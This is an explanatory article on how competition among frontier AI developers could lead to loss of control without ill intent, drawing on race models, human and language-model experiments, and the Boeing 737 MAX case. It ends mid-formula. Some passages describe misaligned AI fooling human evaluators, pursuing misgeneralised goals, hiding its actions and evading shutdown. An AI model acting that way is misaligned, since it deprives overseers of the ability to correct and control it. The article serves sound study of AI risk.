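# Losing control of AI through competition between developers, without malicious actors

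## What loss of control without malicious actors means

Loss of control, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Many researchers worry that competition could cause it without the villain usual in films and novels, whether a person who turns a powerful system on others or a machine that comes to hate its makers. Competition between companies and states could lead them to build and rely on AI systems that they cannot keep under control, even though nearly everyone involved would like the result to be safe.

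The competitors that matter most are the frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of them, partly because entry is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments increasingly treat the outcome of this competition as economically and strategically important. The competition is a race in that each participant gains by moving fast enough to arrive first or avoid falling behind.

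### The claim as a chain of four links

The argument from competition to lost control has four steps, and each of them could fail:

1. Rivals gain from speed.
2. Speed displaces safety effort, meaning the time, staff, computing power and forgone speed that a developer spends on making its systems safe.
3. The less safe systems that result gain wide reach or authority.
4. People cannot regain control of them.

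The first two links arise from a trade-off that Bengio and colleagues point out: a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Economists call such harm an externality, and developers give it too little weight because it falls on others. Competition and this externality together make the race a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by not doing so.

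*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a military example with invented figures. A commander believes that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, and that forgoing them carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The commander may well accept the 10 percent risk, and so may the commander on the other side, even though neither wants a catastrophe.

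Developers in a hurry don't necessarily cut safety work, though. They still have reasons to fund it if buyers avoid unreliable products or if safety research also makes models more useful.

The third link is where people deploy the systems. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding processes are (running a power grid, for example), what resources the system can access, and what it has permission to do. A flaw that may only embarrass a company in a customer-service chatbot could do much more damage in a system that can rent computing power and copy files. Competition matters again here, because tight permissions and slow rollouts take time and money, so firms under pressure have a reason to skimp on them.

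AI research may be the most consequential job anyone could give an AI system. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suggest they might make many decades of progress in a few months. The thought experiment leaves out things the copies could not speed up, such as the supply of chips. Even a much smaller speedup would increase the reward for moving fast and leave people less time to check each new system.

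Whether people could regain control depends partly on whether the AI systems are misaligned and what they can do. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. This can happen because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for their goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making more of them right. Misalignment can also happen because a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake is harmless in a game, but a misaligned system becomes hard to bring back under control when it can also hide what it is doing, carry out long plans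 and evade attempts to shut it down.

People could lose control suddenly if a misaligned AI system undermined its overseers. A gradual loss doesn't require a misaligned system. People could come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take back control of them, even though each system does what its users ask. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "active" and "passive" loss of control. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a system could also undermine its overseers slowly.

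Evidence for one link in an account of catastrophe does not establish the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about every link, and an example with invented probabilities shows why. Suppose the first link, that rivals gain from speed, has a probability of 0.9, the second 0.7 if the first holds, the third 0.5 if the first two hold, and the last 0.2 if all the others do. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.063. Proving the first link would raise this only to 0.07, while doubling the last probability would double the total. Even many documents showing that companies hurry therefore cannot settle whether the whole chain holds. The links also depend on each other, because the same pressure that cuts testing speeds up deployment.

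Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between AI progress and oversight as a gap, G(t) = A(t) − K(t), where A(t) is what AI systems can consequentially do at time t and K(t) is the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever A grows faster than K. A race between developers could widen it by speeding up A and by depriving K of resources. The formula is a short way to ask whether oversight is keeping up with progress, but it can't be used to compute a risk, because nobody has a common unit for A and K, and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin.

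### Misuse, accident and structure

No step in the chain requires ill will, so the risk does not fit easily into the usual categories of danger from AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most analysts used two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for example by forging a video to disrupt politics. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way its developers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

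They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They asked analysts to look as well at what is now called structural risk, which comes from the incentives and circumstances that shape actors' decisions rather than from one actor's malice or error. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their test is to imagine someone better motivated or more competent in the place of whoever was closest to the harm. If the danger would drop sharply, that person was the problem, but if it would stay about the same, the situation needs attention.

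One historical example, which scholars still dispute, is the European railway system of 1914. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, this helped turn defensive decisions into a world war.

AI can change the situation in which people act, and the situation can change how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear deterrence as an example of the first. If AI-assisted surveillance let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensive government might feel pushed to escalate early in a crisis. The second matters more for a race between developers, and their example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the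 victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit, pressures that better vision software would not have removed.

### Where published classifications put competition

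Later authors have kept parts of this scheme and moved others. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they put loss of control under malfunctions. They discuss competition in a later chapter, as one of the market failures that make every risk harder to manage, rather than listing it as a separate risk. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, make the "AI race" one of four sources of catastrophe and label it environmental or structural. They also state as a judgement, without deriving it, that a failure to coordinate and stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

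*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes race dynamics as an "amplifier" that makes risks in all its categories more likely and more severe.

| Classification | Main categories | Place of loss of control | Place of competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions; the passive form partly under systemic risks | A market failure that hampers risk management |
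| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs, and also AI race where people cede control | A source of risk in its own right |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Misalignment and systemic risks | An amplifier of all categories |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure, competitive deployment | A possible result of several pathways | A separate pathway |

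These authors disagree less about the facts than the table suggests. All of them think that competition can make AI more dangerous, and Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fit no single category. But the choice of category matters to a reader who wants to know how large the danger from competition is. In a list of malfunctions, that reader will find a misaligned system but may never learn that its developer had cut the tests to meet a launch date. "Systemic" is also easy to confuse with "structural". Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from wide deployment across society, such as job losses, whereas "structural" refers to the incentives behind a decision, which can cause an ordinary malfunction.

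### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of this. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a type the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified only in March 2017.

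Larger engines made the MAX unstable in certain critical situations, so Boeing added flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and it could activate repeatedly while the pilots tried to bring the nose up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation, also identifies faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond as a factor in the crashes. On these facts, the crashes were accidents in the sense defined above.

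When the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) announced its findings, it listed production pressure first among five themes. It described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, a new aircraft from its European rival Airbus. The committee found that this pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs, stay on schedule and keep the production line moving.

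The evidence that competition contributed to the 737 MAX crashes is weaker than the evidence for their technical cause. Democratic staff wrote the House report. In a statement carried by AJOT, the committee's senior Republicans drew a different lesson from a separate timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. They said that the FAA had followed its certification process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* criticized the finding about Airbus for relying partly on a newspaper article. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020), the inspector general criticized Boeing for not telling the FAA about the scope and potential safety impact of its changes to MCAS, but rivalry is only one possible motive for that. Hendrycks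 and colleagues write as though competition with Airbus led directly to MCAS. The official record provides good evidence that Boeing was under competitive pressure, but the claim that this pressure led to particular engineering decisions is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

Rivalry alone doesn't explain the crashes either. The House report acknowledges significant advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades, and Boeing and Airbus were competing throughout that time. The effect of competitive pressure depends on the checks around it, and in this case the checks were poor. According to the House findings summarised in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", and some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf did not alert it to possible safety problems.

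The case covers the first three links of the chain. Boeing had reason to hurry, safety suffered, and flawed software gained authority over passenger aircraft. The case doesn't include the fourth link, because after the second crash regulators grounded the MAX and engineers redesigned MCAS so that it would not operate repeatedly. Advanced AI would pose a different kind of danger if nobody could take it out of service.

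### Reckless, negligent and merely hurried

Three imaginary developers illustrate the borders between the categories. Each released a model whose dangerous behaviour more testing would have exposed. The reckless developer saw the warning in its own results but released the model anyway, to launch before a rival. The negligent developer never ran a test that any competent team would have run. The careful developer planned six months of testing but cut it to two when it learned that its competitors would launch by then, reasoning that a late release would only let less careful firms take the market.

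None of these developers wanted harm, so none of them committed misuse. "Accident" fits the negligent developer fairly well and the reckless one badly. Krueger (2023) argues more generally, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, that a known side effect is not an accident. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, set out the finer scale that lawyers use: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident (a chance one could not be expected to know about).

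The same case can become more blameworthy as people learn more about the risk. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that MAX aircraft could have more than 15 fatal accidents over roughly 45 years of service if MCAS was left unchanged, Good Morning America reported. However the original design work is judged, anyone who knew of that estimate was now weighing a known risk.

The ladder grades what a person knew, but it reveals little about why they went ahead. The replacement test is more useful for that. If equally careful managers took over the careful developer, nothing would change, because they would face the same rivals and the same two months. The risk in that case is entirely structural. If careful managers took over the reckless developer, the danger would fall, but perhaps not far, because they would then face the careful developer's problem. How much removing a reckless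 actor reduces the danger therefore depends on how much competitive pressure the replacement faces.

Some people suspect that calling a risk "structural" excuses developers. Rohin Shah, replying to Krueger, observed that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger had the opposite worry, that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. Both concerns are fair and they are compatible, because competitive pressure can lead a company to cut its testing without excusing the company.

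### Different causes, different remedies

These labels matter most when choosing a remedy. Governments and developers can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous systems and punishing offenders. Engineers can address defects by testing more, making systems more robust and learning to interpret their inner workings. These measures are only partly effective when the problem lies in the incentives, and the remedy then has to apply to several competitors at once. A regulation that binds all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Legal liability can make a company bear some of the external cost it causes, although Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice. Rivals might also agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

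The best-known voluntary measure is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Each framework binds only the developer that publishes it, so it helps a negligent developer that needs a checklist more than a careful one whose difficulty is what other developers are doing.

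Fixing the defect in the 737 MAX left problems at Boeing and the FAA unresolved. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reported that in February 2021 the inspector general still saw much work ahead on weaknesses in the FAA's certification guidance and processes. The United States at least had a regulator to reform. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority stands above national governments, so governments would have to agree on limits, find technical means of monitoring compliance, and credibly punish violations.

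The remedies overlap. If research makes safety work cheaper or faster, developers lose less by being careful, which weakens the second link of the chain even without a treaty.

### Does "structural" explain too much?

A critic can fairly ask what the word "structural" excludes, since every crash has a budget or a deadline behind it and most people who misuse a technology have an incentive to do so. An explanation that fits every disaster doesn't help to tell them apart. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* has a later comment from its writer, who partly accepts this objection and says the term mostly adds needless abstraction. On that view, it is enough to remember that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence, incentives or a mixture, and "mostly incentives" has no clear meaning.

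The essay offers a better reply, which is to treat structure as a perspective on any risk instead of treating structural risks as a separate category. It then makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, but one can still ask how much a particular danger would fall if the incentives changed, compared with what other measures would achieve. The answer could show that the claim about competition is false. Competition would explain very little if developers spent as much on safety with a close rival as without one, or if new leadership at one company sharply reduced the danger whatever the others did.

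The effect of competition is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the development of frontier AI without it. The evidence therefore has to come from models of competition, experiments, and what companies did when the pressure on them rose.

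## Why developers who all want safety may each choose too little

Suppose two companies are building the same kind of AI system. Each can develop it safely, or cut its safety effort and go faster. Both want to avoid a failure because both would suffer from it. But each company's choice still depends on what it can expect to earn, given what the other does.

In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a safe company advances one step per round and an unsafe one advances 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Two safe companies split the prize and each earn 1 a round, for a total of 59 each. A safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and earns only 0.6 a round, for a total of 5.4. Its rival wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 a round, for a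 total of 121.6. Two unsafe companies split the prize and each earn 2 a round, for a total of 68 each. However, an unsafe company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything, so its expected earnings shrink as that risk grows.

| This company | Its rival | Expected earnings, 30% setback risk | Expected earnings, 60% setback risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 |
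| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 85.1 | 48.6 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 47.6 | 27.2 |

With a 30 percent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A company does better by being unsafe whether its rival is safe (85.1 against 59) or unsafe (47.6 against 5.4). Both therefore choose to be unsafe and make 47.6 each, although each would have made 59 if both had been safe. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* says that scholars of international politics have modelled arms races in the same way, as situations where both sides would gain from disarming but neither wants to disarm alone.

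With a 60 percent risk, the same game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. If its rival is safe, a company now does best by being safe too (a payoff of 59 against 48.6), so mutual caution is stable. Mutual haste is also stable, because a company facing an unsafe rival gets 27.2 by being unsafe too and 5.4 by being safe.

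If a company thinks its rival will be safe with probability q, its expected payoff is 59q + 5.4(1 − q) from being safe and 48.6q + 27.2(1 − q) from being unsafe. Being safe has the higher expected payoff only if q is above about 0.68. Two companies can therefore both want the safe outcome, and each know that the other wants it, but still choose to be unsafe because neither is confident enough that the other will be safe.

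For companies that stick to one choice throughout, both earn more if both are unsafe when the setback risk is below about 13 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between about 13 and 51 percent, and a stag hunt from there up to about 92 percent. Above that, being safe is best whatever the rival does. A greater danger therefore makes caution easier to sustain, but only because the company that takes the risk also bears the loss. If a company lost its earnings in only half of the failures it caused, with outsiders bearing the rest, it would treat a true risk of 60 percent as 30 percent, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

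Mutual caution is also more fragile than the table suggests. A company could take one unsafe step at the start and then copy its rival. Against a rival that is always safe, it would stay half a step ahead and take the whole prize at very little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that once this strategy is available, always being safe is not stable at any of the risk levels they studied (10, 60 and 90 percent). At 90 percent, the stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Caution is this fragile partly because, in the model, a company that is barely ahead wins the whole prize.

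### A race in which teams choose how much risk to take

Real developers can choose anything between full safety and none. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which they do. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and five quantities settle what happens:

- Capability, c, measures how quickly a team could build AI if it took no precautions. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
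- Safety, s, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race.
- The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Otherwise the winner's project succeeds.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

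Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues call public information. The leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

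s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because it would lose the race with a higher level and add risk for no gain with a lower one.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.2, which would give it about a 20 percent chance of success. That is worth no more to it than a 40 percent chance that the leader succeeds, an outcome it values half as much as its own success, so it stays behind. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Although neither team has become more careless or less competent, both mind losing more.

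Both teams in this example know the exact odds, and neither prefers a disaster to any other outcome. Better warnings about the danger wouldn't change their choices, so the model shows how developers could understand the stakes and still take too little care. The model is less useful for estimating the size of the danger, which depends heavily on µ. If µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. For two teams with public information and enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent when µ is 1 but only about 10 percent when µ is 10. Nobody has measured µ for frontier AI, and finding out how much speed developers gain by cutting safety effort would require studying how actual companies behave.

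Enmity may be easier to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model. Before anyone wins, all the companies promise to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, so each would mind losing less. Suppose they pledge half of such profits and regard the donated money as 40 percent as bad as a disaster (on the same scale as enmity). The formula then multiplies enmity by 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.64. However, the companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

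### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The averages below follow from their formulas, with µ set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
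| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the first row, an ignorant team has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety a little would raise that chance a little, but would also add risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. With enmity of only 0.5, the cut isn't worth making. Once both teams know their capabilities, they know whether the race is close. The leader can choose full safety and stay ahead only if its lead is at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, it has to take some risk to stay ahead. Races with very large leads don't offset this added risk, because the leader can't go beyond full safety.

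Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous in every row of this comparison. But Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The result about information does not always hold. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

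Information about a rival can concern its caution as well as its capability. In the stag hunt, a company needs to know whether its rival is being careful, and good evidence of that could raise q above the level at which caution is the better choice. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recommended more transparency between companies to encourage this kind of cooperation. In practice, it is hard for a developer to show that it is careful without also disclosing its capability, since a detailed account of how it tested a model tends to reveal what the model can do.

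### What makes holding back more likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the policy paper behind OpenAI's recommendation, examines these incentives more broadly. It identifies five conditions that make it more likely that all companies will maintain an acceptable level of safety effort. Each condition has a counterpart in the payoff table.

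| Condition | Meaning | Change to the 60% column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | Companies expect each other to be careful | A higher q |
| Shared upside | Mutual caution pays well | Raise 59 |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rivals are not careful | Raise 5.4 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by undercutting careful rivals | Lower 48.6 |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste costs everyone a lot | Lower 27.2 |

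The conditions can substitute for each other. If a careful company's payoff when its rival cheats were 20 instead of 5.4, it would need to be only 41 percent sure that the rival won't cheat, down from 68 percent. This matters because giving a careful company some protection may be easier than creating trust between competitors.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and even the developer may struggle to measure it. Much of the harm may fall on third parties. A company can also lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to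 distinguish between a failure that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Better tests and better law could change several of these conditions.

The argument also depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some business scholars have argued that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as one of more pessimistic scenarios. Their analysis does not require a finish line, though, because companies that are always trying to stay ahead of each other also have a reason to hurry, particularly when the gap between them is small.

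Companies could agree to keep up their safety testing and still compete on price, quality and research. Limiting the agreement to safety also matters legally, because companies in a price war face a collective action problem too, and antitrust law exists partly to stop them from solving it at their customers' expense.

### When the race calls for regulation

Caution sometimes spreads among developers even without an agreement. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when this happens in a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones and suffer a setback with probability p.

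When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than anything a developer earns along the way. Two unsafe developers reach and share the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones, but they lose it with probability p. They are therefore better off both being safe if (1 − p)s < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether developers will choose to be safe depends on what each earns by it. Suppose a developer is as likely to meet a safe rival as an unsafe one. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it moves s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback. Being safe earns more only if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p) × s × 3/2, so p must exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

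If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they tend to become unsafe, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, the danger to themselves makes developers careful. Han and colleagues found that below 0.33, forcing developers to be safe would lower their average earnings. With more than two teams in the race, regulation also helps at higher levels of risk, and there is no longer a range in which caution spreads without it. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

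In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, and caution spreads more easily than in a short race. Developers may even be more careful than is good for them, and in that case Han and colleagues warn against too much monitoring.

Their warnings about over-regulation depend on measuring welfare by the racers' average payoff alone. In one version of the model, a setback also hurts the other racers, but no version counts the public's losses. If those losses were counted, mutual safety would be preferable at risks below 0.33 as well. The case for leaving low-risk races unregulated is reasonable when a faulty product mostly hurts its maker, but much weaker when people might lose control of the system.

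### How people play

People may not behave like the players in such models, so Fernández Domingos and Han had volunteers play the game on which this section's payoff table is based. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. They could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Each race was for a prize worth £2, lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

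A player's risk of the setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. As in the table, only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback.

After the first round, players were unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, the figure was 64 percent. A test of each person's appetite for risk, based on a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

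The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a player had chosen safely in the previous round and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The finding in the paper's title is that players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). After making an unsafe choice, players were somewhat more likely to make another if they were ahead, which is the opposite pattern. A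 simpler analysis that did not separate these situations found no clear effect of falling behind. None of this was part of the original plan, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that falling behind always makes people reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states and finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the experiment itself, a player who stayed behind kept all their earnings from the rounds and faced no setback.

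The most important limitation for the wider argument about AI is that nobody played the same game without a rival or with a weaker reward for winning. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people behave within a race, especially how unsafe choices spread from one player to another. It can't show how much more safely they would have played without the race.

### How language models play

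*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with language models in place of people. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors, so this was not an independent check. Seven models each provided 60 records of play in two-player races. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The human figure was 56 percent.

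GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, at 54 percent, but its play differed from people's in other ways. The researchers grouped similar records and found eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among the human participants. About 13 percent of the records fitted none of these patterns, compared with about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. Most of the other models kept to a much narrower range of play than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, acting unsafely in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was lowest and in almost none when it was highest.

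Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe choices. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, the player in last place was unsafe 33 percent of the time and the leader 20 percent, in line with the human finding. When the researchers told the model to act as a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, with 50 percent for the player in last place and 63 percent for the leader. The reversal may be because players that make many unsafe moves tend to end up in the lead. With GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference. The instructions had a much larger effect. In the models tested for this, moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

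It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven, so its errors don't show that the others were confused, but the others have not passed the same test. The results are weak evidence of how companies would behave. They are more relevant to a company that wants to hand strategic decisions to an AI system, since a few words in the system's instructions could determine how much risk it takes.

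### What the games leave out

Some of the omissions make the games too pessimistic. The players can't talk to each other, sign contracts or build a reputation over years, and no regulator can step in during the game. Safety work only slows players down, although a real developer may need some of the same work to make a product that customers will use. Many people in companies also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven by profit alone in order to study a worst case, and caution that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

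Other omissions make them too optimistic. Participants in the experiment could read their exact risk on a screen, while a developer has to estimate it, and the one that underestimates it most will be inclined to move fastest. The game also leaves out harm to people outside it. Its losses are limited and known in advance, and a setback cost a participant a few pounds.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also omits time, since each team chooses its safety level only once. A real developer can hurry while its systems are weak and slow down as they become dangerous, or it can plan to slow down and then find that its rivals have not. Studying these choices requires models in which developers can change their speed over time.

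## How several companies sharing one danger set their speed

In a model that includes time, going slower can reduce the danger even if every company ends up with the same technology, because safety researchers learn more in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how long competing companies would take if each chose its own speed, and how long they would take under one rule binding them all. The paper covers a takeoff period, from the first AI system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

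### What the companies do with their computing power

Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. In the main version of the model, a company chooses only its capability research share, x, and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research stays at 5 percent and the rest goes to serving customers.

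Capability runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Progress depends on the square root of research computing power, so a company needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. Progress also speeds up as the models begin to help with research, and by the end the same chips achieve ten times as much as at the start. At full speed the period takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the capability scale and 3 for the second.

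Each company's total computing power doubles every six months, whatever speed it has chosen, which weakens the effect of slowing down. A company that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. Its hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which it strikes, given that it has not struck yet:

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

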